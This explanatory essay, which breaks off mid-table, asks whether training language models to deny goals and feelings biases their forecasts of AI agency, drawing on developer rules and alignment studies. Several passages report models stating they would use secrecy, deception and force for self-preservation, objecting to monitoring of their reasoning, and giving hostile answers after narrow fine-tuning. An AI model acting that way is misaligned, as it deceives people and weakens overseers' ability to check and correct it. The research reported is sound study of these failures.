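# Does training AI models to deny goals and feelings make them underrate how agentic future AI will be?

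## What self-effacement, agency and a biased forecast mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Developers then give the model a second round of training, called post-training, to shape how it behaves as an assistant, including which requests it refuses, its tone and how it describes itself. Many developers have used post-training to teach their models to deny having goals, feelings or a will of their own. Here, *self-effacement* means a model's trained habit of denying or playing down its own goals, feelings, autonomy or importance.

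Developers have reasons for this training, which their published rules explain in more detail. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, mention that a chatbot's claims to an inner life can reinforce delusions in some users, give the system a way to manipulate people and distort how much people trust it. The denials may also be true. Even then, training a model to make them could do harm if it also made the model predict that other systems will be less agentic.

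Suppose a user in 2026 asks a model whether it has goals, and it answers, "I have no goals." The user then asks how independently AI systems will act in 2029, and the model predicts that they will still be tools that carry out short instructions under close supervision. The evidence may support that prediction. The model's information may instead be out of date, because every model has a knowledge cut-off, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and text from before that date describes weaker systems. Or the denial in the first answer may have influenced the second. The user can't tell which explanation is right from the two answers alone.

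The spillover explanation requires that post-training produces the denials and that they spread from the model's account of itself to its account of AI in general. The denials must also change what the model expects AI systems to do, as well as what it expects them to feel, and make its predictions too low. No published study appears to test all of these steps in one experiment. Much of the difficulty is in the step from feeling to doing, because people use "agency" for both.

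### Acting and feeling

*Behavioural agency* is the capacity to pursue an outcome over many steps, adapting to obstacles, with little human direction. It implies nothing about experience. *Mind attribution* is saying that something has mental states such as intentions, feelings, free will or consciousness. A person can believe that a system has a lot of behavioural agency but no mind.

The standard example is a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a human opponent might predict its next move. The opponent could work through the program's instructions or trace the physics of the circuits, but the best machines of the time were already too complex for either method. The opponent could still predict the move by assuming that the machine had the goal of winning and certain information about the board, and then finding the best move given both. Dennett called this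 the intentional stance. It is useful because it predicts the machine's moves, whether or not the machine is conscious. A player who dislikes talk of goals can refuse to use it, but will then lose to the machine.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give AlphaZero as an example of a chess program that does more than play out what its programmers put in. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself and came up with entirely novel moves. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. However, it could act only on a board with fixed rules, so its agency was very narrow.

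List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and states encoding how it would like them to be, and that can act on its environment on the basis of both. Firms can meet these conditions. Economists model a firm as an agent that maximises profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit that model better than any individual human does. A random crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because treating it as an agent explains nothing about where the people in it go.

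Whether a company feels anything is a separate dispute from whether it is an agent. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) observed that philosophers fairly widely accept group agents, but tentatively argued, against a colleague, that such groups have no conscious experience. Economists can predict how firms will set prices without settling whether firms are conscious.

Researchers who study AI systems have written definitions in the same spirit. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it:

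- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

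Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would do the rest. They limit their work to agency and set aside experience and consciousness. They also warn that people who think AI agency is impossible in principle will not notice when they are handing their agency over to machines. That warning was about people, but a model that has learned to treat the idea of AI agency as confused could make the same mistake in its forecasts.

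In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) says an AI system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of mental states such as beliefs and goals, and to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward considers these two statements essentially equivalent, and they may well be for a human analyst who takes Dennett's view of goal-talk. But if post-training has taught a self-effacing model to reject words like "beliefs" and "goals" for AI, the model may reject the first statement and then the second as well, although the second is about observable behaviour.

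People can make the same mistake when they read research results. Kim and colleagues had models rate their own "agency" alongside consciousness, sentience, personhood and soul. A low rating on that list means the model attributes little mind to itself. It doesn't measure how long a project the model predicts an AI system will finish in 2029.

### What the question asks for

An *agency forecast* is a prediction of how much behavioural agency future AI systems will show. Whether the answer to a question is such a forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded.

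"Will AI have goals of its own?" is a poor way to ask how agentic future AI will be. The word "goals" encourages a statement about minds, and "of its own" adds the condition that nobody else supplied the goal. Chai and Railton point out that humans still specify most of the goals of present AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and that such systems can still have agency. A model could therefore answer "no" while expecting AI systems to run whole projects by themselves. There is also no agreed way to check, in 2029, whether the answer was right.

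A much better question is "Will an AI system finish a month-long software project without human help?" *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives part of the reason, which is that one can gauge the complexity of the goals a system handles by comparing the length of its tasks with the time humans need for comparable work. For anyone to be able to check the answer, the question still needs a date, a description of what the system receives at the start, a definition of "finish" (for instance, passing a set of tests that the system hasn't seen) and a required success rate.

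Many questions fall between these two, including "How agentic will AI be?" It sounds empirical, but the answer depends on how "agentic" is defined. Computer science traditionally defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) notes, includes a thermostat. That paper treats agency as a spectrum and finds that existing definitions usually count a system as more agentic if it needs less supervision. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also proposes a graded definition, with separate levels for qualities such as autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and interaction with the environment. Two forecasters who rate future AI as "moderately agentic" may therefore have quite different systems in mind.

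Human experts' forecasts also depend on wording. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, review a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the full automation of labour by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two descriptions sound similar. Some of the gap is reasonable, because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of a single definition can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. A ten-year difference between a model's forecast and an expert's is therefore weak evidence that training affected the model's forecast if the two answered differently worded questions.

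They also distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and how it affects society. The question "How independently will AI systems act in 2029?" doesn't specify which of these it is about. The best system in a laboratory might be able to work alone for a month while most companies still require an employee to approve each step. A forecast of close supervision would then be accurate for deployment but not for capability.

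### Bias, error and uncertainty

A single wrong forecast doesn't show a bias. The *signed error* of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome, so it is negative when the forecast was too low and positive when it was too high. *Bias* is the average signed error over many forecasts:

bias = [(forecast₁ − outcome₁) + … + (forecastₙ − outcomeₙ)] / n

Two hypothetical models answer four forecasting questions, each about a different field of work. For each field, they predict the longest task, in hours of skilled human labour, that an AI system will complete unaided by a given date.

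| Question | Outcome | Model A's forecast | A's signed error | Model B's forecast | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 16 | +6 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | −5 | 12 | −8 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | −6 | 36 | +6 |
| 4 | 40 | 31 | −9 | 36 | −4 |
| Average | 25 | 19 | −6 | 25 | 0 |

Both models miss by six hours on average, ignoring the sign of the error. Model A's forecasts are always too low, so its bias is −6 hours. Model B's errors look random, and its bias is zero. Reporting only the average size of the errors would make the models look equally good and hide the difference that matters here, which is their bias.

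When a question asks for a date, a *positive* signed error (forecast minus outcome) means that the model underrated how agentic AI would be. For example, if a model predicts that some feat of autonomy will come in 2032 and it comes in 2029, the error is +3 years.

A model can be honestly uncertain without being biased. Suppose it gives a 30% probability to each of ten events, and three of them happen. If each error is the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, the errors are −0.7 three times and +0.3 seven times. They average zero, so the forecasts show no bias. If six of the events had happened, the average would have been −0.3, an underestimate. A model that hedges a great deal may sound timid about the future of AI, but hedging doesn't by itself lower the average forecast.

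Ten questions about AI also provide less evidence than ten independent questions would, since most of the answers may depend on one underlying trend. If progress outruns nearly everyone's expectations, even careful forecasters with no trained habit of self-denial will forecast too low on most of the ten. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, experts' median date for human-level machines moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. A model whose training data stop before such a revision will tend to repeat the older, later date. *Downplaying*, meaning agency forecasts that are lower than the evidence or the later outcome warrants, can therefore be judged by two standards. The model with old data was too low compared with the outcome, but it may have done nothing wrong given the evidence it had. Only a shortfall against that evidence would suggest that something in its training had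 pushed the number down.

### A bias in the other direction

Like self-effacement, *pro-AI favouritism* could bias these forecasts. It is the tendency to rate AI, or things connected with AI, more highly than comparable things on the same evidence. For example, a model might score a plan higher after learning that an AI company wrote it. Researchers have measured preferences of this general kind.

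Favouritism towards AI should normally raise a model's forecasts of agency. A model that overrates AI products should also overrate what they can do, and a system that can do more should need less help to finish a month-long project. Developers' announcements and enthusiastic press coverage in the training data would also raise the forecasts. But a model that favours AI might instead present it as safe and obedient, which would lower its forecasts of independent action.

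If self-effacement and favouritism do bias forecasts in opposite directions, their effects can cancel out. Suppose self-effacement takes six hours off a model's average forecast of task length and favouritism adds six. The measured bias would be zero, and a developer who then trained away only the favouritism would produce a model whose forecasts were six hours too low on average. An average signed error shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, but it can't identify the causes.

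### Models already help to write forecasts

All this matters more now that analysts use language models to draft professional work on the future of AI. The RAND report is a well-documented case. Between October and December 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 generated drafts from the lead researcher's outlines. The human team checked citations, added recent publications and revised the text many times. Sarma and colleagues state that human judgement guided all substantive decisions and that the prose was "primarily machine-generated".

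The reviewers found invented and misattributed citations, outdated information, conflated concepts, and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. They watched for blind spots the models might share, and saw no systematic pattern of errors that biased the analysis in one direction. That is reassuring about errors a reviewer can catch by checking sources, but a mild bias would be harder to see. A draft can cite every survey correctly and still spend three paragraphs on the obstacles to autonomous systems and one sentence on the case for them. Using models from three companies offers limited protection if all three trained their models to make similar denials.

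The report also had to choose what to forecast. It mainly defines artificial general intelligence as AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work, a definition that "emphasizes measurable task performance rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". There are good reasons for that choice, and nothing indicates that a language model made it. But the report is addressed mainly to American policymakers, and it advises them to revisit any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects autonomously. If a model consistently predicts that this point will come later than it does, an analyst who relies on its forecast will advise the government to prepare too late.

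## What developers train models to say about themselves

A self-effacing model may deny its feelings, its goals, its autonomy or its importance. Denials of autonomy and importance are the most relevant to forecasts of how agentic AI will be, for instance when a model has learned to say that it can't act in the world or that its abilities are modest. Developers' published rules cover all four and have changed a good deal since 2022.

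### Sparrow and the first constitution for Claude

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system trained on people's judgements of whether its answers followed a set of rules. The next year, Anthropic adapted several of those rules for its assistant, Claude. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2023), the model should prefer the response least likely to imply that it has "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", or a human life history. Part of the purpose was to stop the assistant passing for a person. Under another principle, it should prefer the response that most accurately represents it as an AI system and not a human.

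The constitution was a list of 58 short principles, which Anthropic used at two points in training. First, the model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle. Then, in reinforcement learning, an AI system compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a single principle from the list, and the model learned to produce answers like the chosen ones. About a quarter of the principles concern how the assistant presents itself, and the main ones fall under the four kinds of denial as follows.

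| Kind of denial | What the preferred response does | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Avoids implying preferences, feelings or opinions | The assistant |
| Feelings and goals | Avoids implying any desire or emotion | "An AI system" |
| Goals | Shows goals that serve humanity and not the AI's own interests | The assistant |
| Autonomy | Avoids implying that it can or will act in the world, except by writing a response | The assistant |
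| Autonomy | Prefers humans to be in control | The assistant |
| Importance | Shows humility and avoids unnecessary capabilities and powers | The assistant |
| Importance | Avoids implying that AI systems have or care about a lasting identity | AI systems in general |

The list isn't consistent about goals. One principle rewards answers that imply the AI has no desires, while another rewards answers that imply it "only has desires for the good of humanity". A model trained on both could learn to deny having goals or to claim only benevolent ones. A year later, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a paper on aligning a model with public input, reproduced many of the principles, with this wording unchanged.

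The principles about AI systems in general matter most here because they extend the denial beyond the assistant, though only for desire, emotion and identity. None of the 58 principles calls for Claude to minimise its stated impact on the world, which would have been the closest link between this training and forecasts. The nearest is the principle about acting in the world, which Anthropic adopted from Sparrow. It was roughly accurate for a chatbot that could only write text, but a model that generalised it to later systems, which can run programs and use websites, would underrate how agentic they are.

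Research that Anthropic published the same year does include a phrase about impact, but as a test. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether AI feedback could discourage troubling statements. A model trained only to be helpful had listed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival. They said that such statements don't show that a model wants anything, but they worried that a model's stated preferences could guide real actions once models supervised other models or worked on autonomous tasks.

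Researchers trained a preference model, which scores answers, to mark down five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on a self-identity. They then tested it on traits outside its training, including a "desire to maximize impact on world", and it recognised all of them with reasonable success.

The training questions come closer to forecasting than the principles do. For each trait, Kundu and colleagues had a language model write nearly 20,000 questions. One question about power asks the assistant to predict how future changes to its operating parameters might affect its power and influence. The AI judge then chose between two answers using a principle such as which one shows less desire for power and control. A prediction of great power can look like a desire for it, so the judge could have rewarded the lower prediction.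 Kundu and colleagues don't report whether that happened. They tested this preference model as a judge of answers but didn't use it to train an assistant.

### Denials that no rule asked for

In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues replaced the specific principles with a very general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used preference models based on this principle to train assistants with 175 billion parameters. They trained one of these assistants without the usual helpfulness data and published the answers it gave, at successive stages of training, when asked whether it would choose immortality or limitless power.

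At the start of training, the model chose immortality. After 100 training steps it still did, with more caveats. After 250 steps it said that it had no "desires or goals" of its own and was not sentient or conscious. After 500 steps it said that such questions needed human judgement, wisdom and lived experience, "which AI cannot replicate". When asked at that stage what it would do if invisible for a day, it described itself as a digital assistant for tasks like setting reminders, searching the web and organising data.

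A principle that mentions neither feelings nor goals still produced denials of both. With more training, the assistant followed its denials with a modest account of its abilities and a general statement about what AI can't do. The spillover explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Kundu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a fault, and they considered the assistant over-trained after about 250 steps, probably because it had seen no helpfulness data. The statements are also about the present, and nobody asked the assistant for a forecast.

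In a less extreme comparison, Kundu and colleagues asked models whether AIs should live by their own standards or by standards imposed from outside. They generated 17 answers from each model and printed the median one, as ranked by a preference model. An assistant trained on an earlier and longer constitution preferred internal standards. The assistant trained on the single general principle, this time with helpfulness data, denied having any and added that AI systems "should not make autonomous choices about standards and values". A model could hold this view about what AI systems should do and still predict that they will do otherwise, though a careless reader, or a model, might mistake the view for a prediction.

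### The rules since 2025

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". On consciousness, however, the company has moved away from denial. In a forum post, Diacoumis welcomed a change in the Spec, observed by the researcher Rob Long, from categorically denying consciousness to expressing uncertainty about it. This account is second-hand, but it fits what OpenAI's staff have said elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI neither claims nor denies that ChatGPT is conscious, and she separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems to people.

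OpenAI has revised the Spec twice since that October, most recently on 18 August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to what models should say about consciousness. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", whose title refers to what the assistant can do now rather than what later systems will do.

OpenAI is much firmer about goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The company wants them instead to follow a chain of command that gives different degrees of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It says that letting a model decide for itself which instructions serve society would put OpenAI in the position of judging morality for everyone.

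This restricts where a model's goals come from but still allows a lot of agentic behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world, comparing such an agent to a consultant who works within an agreed scope. The agent may take actions, pursue subgoals and incur costs that the user has accepted, and it should prefer reversible steps. In its explanation, OpenAI also says it expects systems to become more autonomous. A model that absorbed the whole position would be unsure whether it is conscious and would claim no independent mission, but it would have no reason to predict that future AI agents will be weak.

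Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of principles in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company says it now prefers to explain its reasons to the model, because a model that understands them can apply broad principles in situations that no rule covers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company is open to the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". This is a large change from the 2023 list, which favored answers that avoided implying any emotion.

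The change on goals is almost as large. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for a model with good values that is honest, thoughtful and "caring about the world". Anthropic is willing to describe its model as having something like purposes, while OpenAI prefers the language of tools and instructions. The constitution also says that encouraging Claude to embrace certain human-like qualities "may be actively desirable", and it calls powerful AI models a new kind of force in the world. Training on that text would hardly teach a model to play down the importance of AI, and it might well raise the model's forecasts of AI agency, if it affects them at all. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

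### Intentions and results

OpenAI warns against reading its Spec as a description of its models. The company usually writes it up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and says training can also lag behind a new rule, teach something that conflicts with it, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave unexpectedly elsewhere. If training a model to describe itself in a certain way also changed its forecasts about future AI, that would be an example of this last problem, so it wouldn't appear in any list of intended behaviour.

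The rules can therefore show what a developer wanted a model to say about itself in a given year. They can't show how often the model says it, and they don't measure forecasts, so finding out what models actually answer requires asking them. A developer can also produce self-effacement without writing a rule for it, as the denials in the experiment with the single general principle show.

### What open-weight models say, and whether they believe it

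In a preliminary study, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) questioned seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine internally. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and OpenAI GPT-OSS families and ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers wrote about 50 general questions on consciousness, such as whether it is true that "you have subjective experiences", and asked each one about the model itself, about large language models in general and about humans. They also asked each question in a negated form. The models could answer only yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to "yes".

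A denial might be a line the model has learned to recite. To check, Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers, simple statistical programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model treats "yes" as the true answer. They used questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. They sometimes told the model to answer "yes" to everything, or "no" to everything, so that the classifiers had to learn to distinguish the model's answer from what it treated as true.

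The table gives the average probability of "yes" on the general questions for the largest model tested in each family. The most accurate classifier's estimate is in brackets.

| Model | Humans | Language models in general | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.98 (0.98) | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.16 (0.09) |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.23 (0.21) |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.96 (0.94) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.10 (0.10) |

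On about 80 further questions about emotions, the three models gave probabilities of 0.03 or lower for themselves. But on questions about senses other than sight, GPT-OSS gave a probability of 0.71, even though it can't hear or smell. This may be because the models misread some questions. Their written reasoning shows that they sometimes took "you" to mean the user and had trouble with double negatives.

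The best classifier's results matched the denials. When the researchers ordered the Qwen model to say "yes" to everything, it claimed to be conscious, but the classifier's estimate stayed below 0.35. Two other classifiers gave ambiguous results on the negated questions, and under the same order the estimate from one of them jumped from about 0.15 to 0.77. Kaiser and Enderby attribute this to the classifiers themselves, which had also been less accurate on test questions with known answers. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends mostly on one method. They also acknowledge a conflict with Berg and colleagues (2025), who found that suppressing internal features associated with deception made models claim consciousness more often. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that those features may track compliance with post-training rather than lying.

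If the classifier is right, these models represent the denial as true rather than just reciting it when asked about themselves. That makes it somewhat more plausible that the denial could affect their other answers. The models were also at least as firm about language models in general as about themselves. But Kaiser and Enderby didn't compare the models with versions from before post-training, so the models could have learned the denial from human writing rather than from post-training. They also asked only about experience, not about what AI systems do or will do.

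The effect of model size varied by family. Among the Qwen models, the probability of answering "yes" to questions about the model's own sentience fell from about 0.47 in the smallest model to below 0.2 in the largest. In the Llama family, the smallest model denied sentience most firmly, but it also assigned a probability of only about 0.35 to the claim that humans are conscious, so it had probably not understood the questions.

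"Trained denial" therefore describes well what DeepMind wanted from Sparrow in 2022 and what Anthropic wanted from Claude in 2023. It fits OpenAI's current rules on goals better than its rules on consciousness, and it fits Anthropic's 2026 constitution poorly. The open-weight models give denials, but the cause is still unknown. Forced-choice questions also hide some of this variety, because a model that would call the question unsettled in conversation must pick "yes" or "no". A study of whether denials lower forecasts therefore has to take the model's version into account. Results from GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, may not hold for a model trained under later rules.

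## How trained denials could carry over into forecasts

The argument that self-effacing training lowers a model's agency forecasts has four premises:

1. Training makes the model deny its own agency.
2. The denial extends from the model itself to AI systems in general.
3. The denial extends from present AI systems to future ones.
4. The denial changes the model's numerical forecasts as well as its wording.

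A reader who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The premises can also be partly true. A model might apply the denial weakly to other AI systems and even more weakly to future ones, so the effect on its forecasts could be too small to matter.

### Whether training causes the denials

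Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba say in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) that post-training generally follows DeepMind's rule for Sparrow against claiming feelings. But models could also have learned their denials from human writing, since people often write that computers don't feel anything.

Results from 2022 count against that explanation. *The state of AI consciousness research*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models of the time strongly endorsed statements like "I am phenomenally conscious". Base models, which have had no post-training, showed the same tendency more weakly. Developers had not yet made it standard to train assistants to deny inner states. So human writing inclined those models towards claiming consciousness. Post-training is the most likely cause of the later reversal, although newer models may also have been trained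 on many chatbot transcripts that contain denials.

The denials also depend on the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg and colleagues told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own cognitive activity, and the models reliably described having experiences. Under comparison prompts, they almost always denied having any. The habit of denial could still affect forecasts even though one instruction can reverse it, because analysts don't put that instruction in front of a forecasting question. The model would answer under the conditions in which it normally gives denials.

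A bigger weakness is that nearly all of this evidence is about consciousness and feelings, while the premise is about agency. Evidence that models are trained to deny autonomy comes mostly from developers' rules, such as Anthropic's 2023 principle against implying that Claude can act in the world. The premise is therefore well supported for feelings, at least in many models, but much less so for autonomy.

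### From the model itself to AI in general

A model can learn something about itself without generalising it to other systems. For example, it can learn that it has no access to the web and still know that other systems do.

But models often give being an AI as the reason for their denial. "As an AI, I don't have goals" implies that no AI has goals, so a model that learns to give such answers may also learn the general claim. The models that Kaiser and Enderby questioned denied that language models in general are conscious at least as firmly as they denied being conscious themselves. Kim and colleagues also found that weakening a model's safety training raised its ratings of both its own mind and chatbots' minds.

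There is some evidence that changing how a model describes itself can change what it says about other systems, though it comes from training a model to claim consciousness rather than deny it. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claimed to be a conscious AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples didn't cover. After training, the model said that language models deserve moral consideration and shouldn't be mere tools, and it objected to people monitoring language models' reasoning. The same training had weaker effects on two open-weight models.

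These are moral opinions, and a model trained on human writing has good reason to connect them with consciousness. It has much less reason to infer that a system without consciousness can't finish a month-long project, since chess computers play well without being conscious. Training on denials might therefore lower the moral status a model grants to AI systems without changing its view of their abilities.

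### What narrow training can change

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model some additional training. They used 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time to questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

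Some of the answers were about AI in general. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AIs, one model wrote that AIs are inherently superior to humans and should rule the world, although it had been fine-tuned only to write code.

A model trained in much the same way on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself. They found a similar effect when the training data contained only numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue number sequences, and then trained another copy of GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The second copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training examples.

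A very small share of the training data can have broad effects. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, a helpful adviser gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

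In another of its experiments, the stories hinted through body language that an adviser disliked working on spreadsheets, though the adviser never said so and always gave good help. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. So a model can pick up an attitude that no character in its training text states. Training a model on answers that deny only its own agency could similarly make it sceptical about AI agency in general.

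This means denials could spread from the model to AI in general, but it doesn't show that they do. The experiments measured how the assistant behaves and what it prefers, and a model's predictions about other systems may be harder to change. The comparison with code that the user had asked for also suggests that a model taught to deny feelings so that it doesn't mislead users may treat the denial as part of being honest, and draw no wider conclusion from it. Betley and colleagues found stronger effects when a question resembled the training data, so a forecasting question with a date and a success rate may be too unlike "Do you have feelings?" to trigger the habit.

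It is also unclear how much of the training data would have to be denials for them to affect forecasts. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. Answers about the assistant's own nature are probably a small minority of a developer's full post-training data. *Story Imprinting* suggests that a small minority, 1.7% in its case, can be enough, but that effect was limited to a specific trigger.

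### From present systems to future ones

A competent model can account for technological change. It can deny that today's AI has independent goals and still predict that the AI of 2029 will run whole projects, just as an engineer in 1900 could say that no aeroplane had flown and expect one to fly soon. This is a strong objection to the idea that trained denials carry over into forecasts, because the denial is consistent with the forecast.

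Whether the objection succeeds depends on the form of the denial. "I can't run programs yet" describes one version of one system, and "yet" suggests that later versions will be able to. "AI has no will of its own" is a claim about AI in general, with no time limit. If it is true because of what AI is, it will be as true of a system in 2035 as of one today. The assistant that Kundu and colleagues over-trained on a single general principle went from saying that it had no goals to saying what AI can't replicate, which is a denial of the second kind.

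Old training data can produce the same low forecast. Asking a model to predict the longest task, in hours of skilled human labour, that an AI system will complete unaided in 2027, 2029 and 2031 could help to separate the two causes. A model with old data should give too low a figure for 2027 but still predict rapid growth, whereas a model that has extended the denial to all AI should predict that task length will level off, because it treats the limit as permanent.

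### From wording to numbers

Developers train models to choose words carefully, so a model may describe future AI as "a tool that assists people" while giving the same numbers as a model that uses bolder language. It could work out the numbers from past trends and published forecasts, then add the trained phrases around them. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that weakening safety training left scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test unchanged, so how a model describes itself seems to have little to do with its command of facts.

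But questions on such a test have settled answers, and forecasting questions don't. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give to each possible future, and a slight reluctance to describe AI as independent could affect those weights without causing any factual error. Consider a hypothetical model that sees three possible values, in hours, for the longest task that AI will complete unaided by some date:

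| Possible future | Hours | Weight without the reluctance | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 40 | 25% | 35% |
| Trend continues | 160 | 50% | 50% |
| Fast progress | 640 | 25% | 15% |
| Average forecast | | 250 hours | 190 hours |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from the fast future to the slow one lowers the average forecast by 24%. The model still lists the same three futures and still rates a continued trend as most likely, so a reader checking its reasoning would find nothing wrong. This can happen only if the model forecasts by weighing possible futures in words. If it extends a trend line from the user's data instead, a trained habit has much less opportunity to affect the forecast.

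### Four pathways and their predictions

The premises don't specify how a trained denial would carry over into a model's forecasts. It could happen in at least four ways, which would produce different patterns of error.

**The model treats itself as typical of AI.** If a model has learned more about itself than about any other AI system, it may base its picture of AI on its trained self-description. Its forecasts of agency should then be lowest for systems much like it, such as chat assistants, and closer to the evidence for driverless cars or warehouse robots. Forecasts about technologies other than AI should be unaffected. *Story Imprinting* shows experimentally that similarity can govern how traits transfer. When stories contained both helpful and dismissive characters, each with a distinctive quirk, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirks more often because those characters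 resembled it. However, those quirks transferred from characters to the assistant, while this pathway requires transfer from the assistant to other AI systems.

**A model may have learned to treat claims about AI minds or AI independence much like the dangerous requests it refuses.** *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) gives some support for this. The paper compares directions in a model's internal activity, which are patterns that correspond to particular concepts. Before post-training, the direction for attributing minds to non-human things was almost unrelated to the one for safety. Afterwards, the two were opposed, so the model represents such attributions somewhat as it represents harmful content.

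If this pathway operates, models should give evasive answers and low forecasts for alarming events, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, but normal forecasts for dull tasks. A model would not need to generalize from itself to other AI systems, because the training would have covered talk of AI agency directly. The 24% estimate for the four-premise argument therefore leaves out one way safety training could lower forecasts.

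**The model keeps to a modest character.** *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from human writing, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. If developers have made that character humble, the model may give the forecasts a humble person would give. If so, it should also avoid bold forecasts on other subjects, such as fusion power or cheap batteries, and should do so less when a user asks it to write as a confident professional forecaster.

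Modesty can raise a forecast as well as lower it, because a cautious forecaster avoids extreme probabilities. A model might give one feat of AI autonomy an 80% chance when it should give 95%, and another a 10% chance when it should give 2%. If the errors go in both directions like this, the cause is probably caution rather than a low opinion of AI.

**The model interprets "agency" as a claim about feelings.** In this case, its expectations may not be biased. It gives a low answer when asked how agentic AI will be in 2029 because it interprets the question as being about will or experience, but when asked which projects AI will finish by itself, it gives the same answer as a model that was never trained to deny goals and feelings. The gap between the two answers would be large, and a one-sentence definition of agency should remove most of it.

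Forecasting questions can avoid the words "agency", "goals" and "autonomy" and cover only what a system will do, for how long and with how much help. This purely behavioural wording should affect each pathway differently.

| Pathway | Where forecasts should be too low | With purely behavioural wording |
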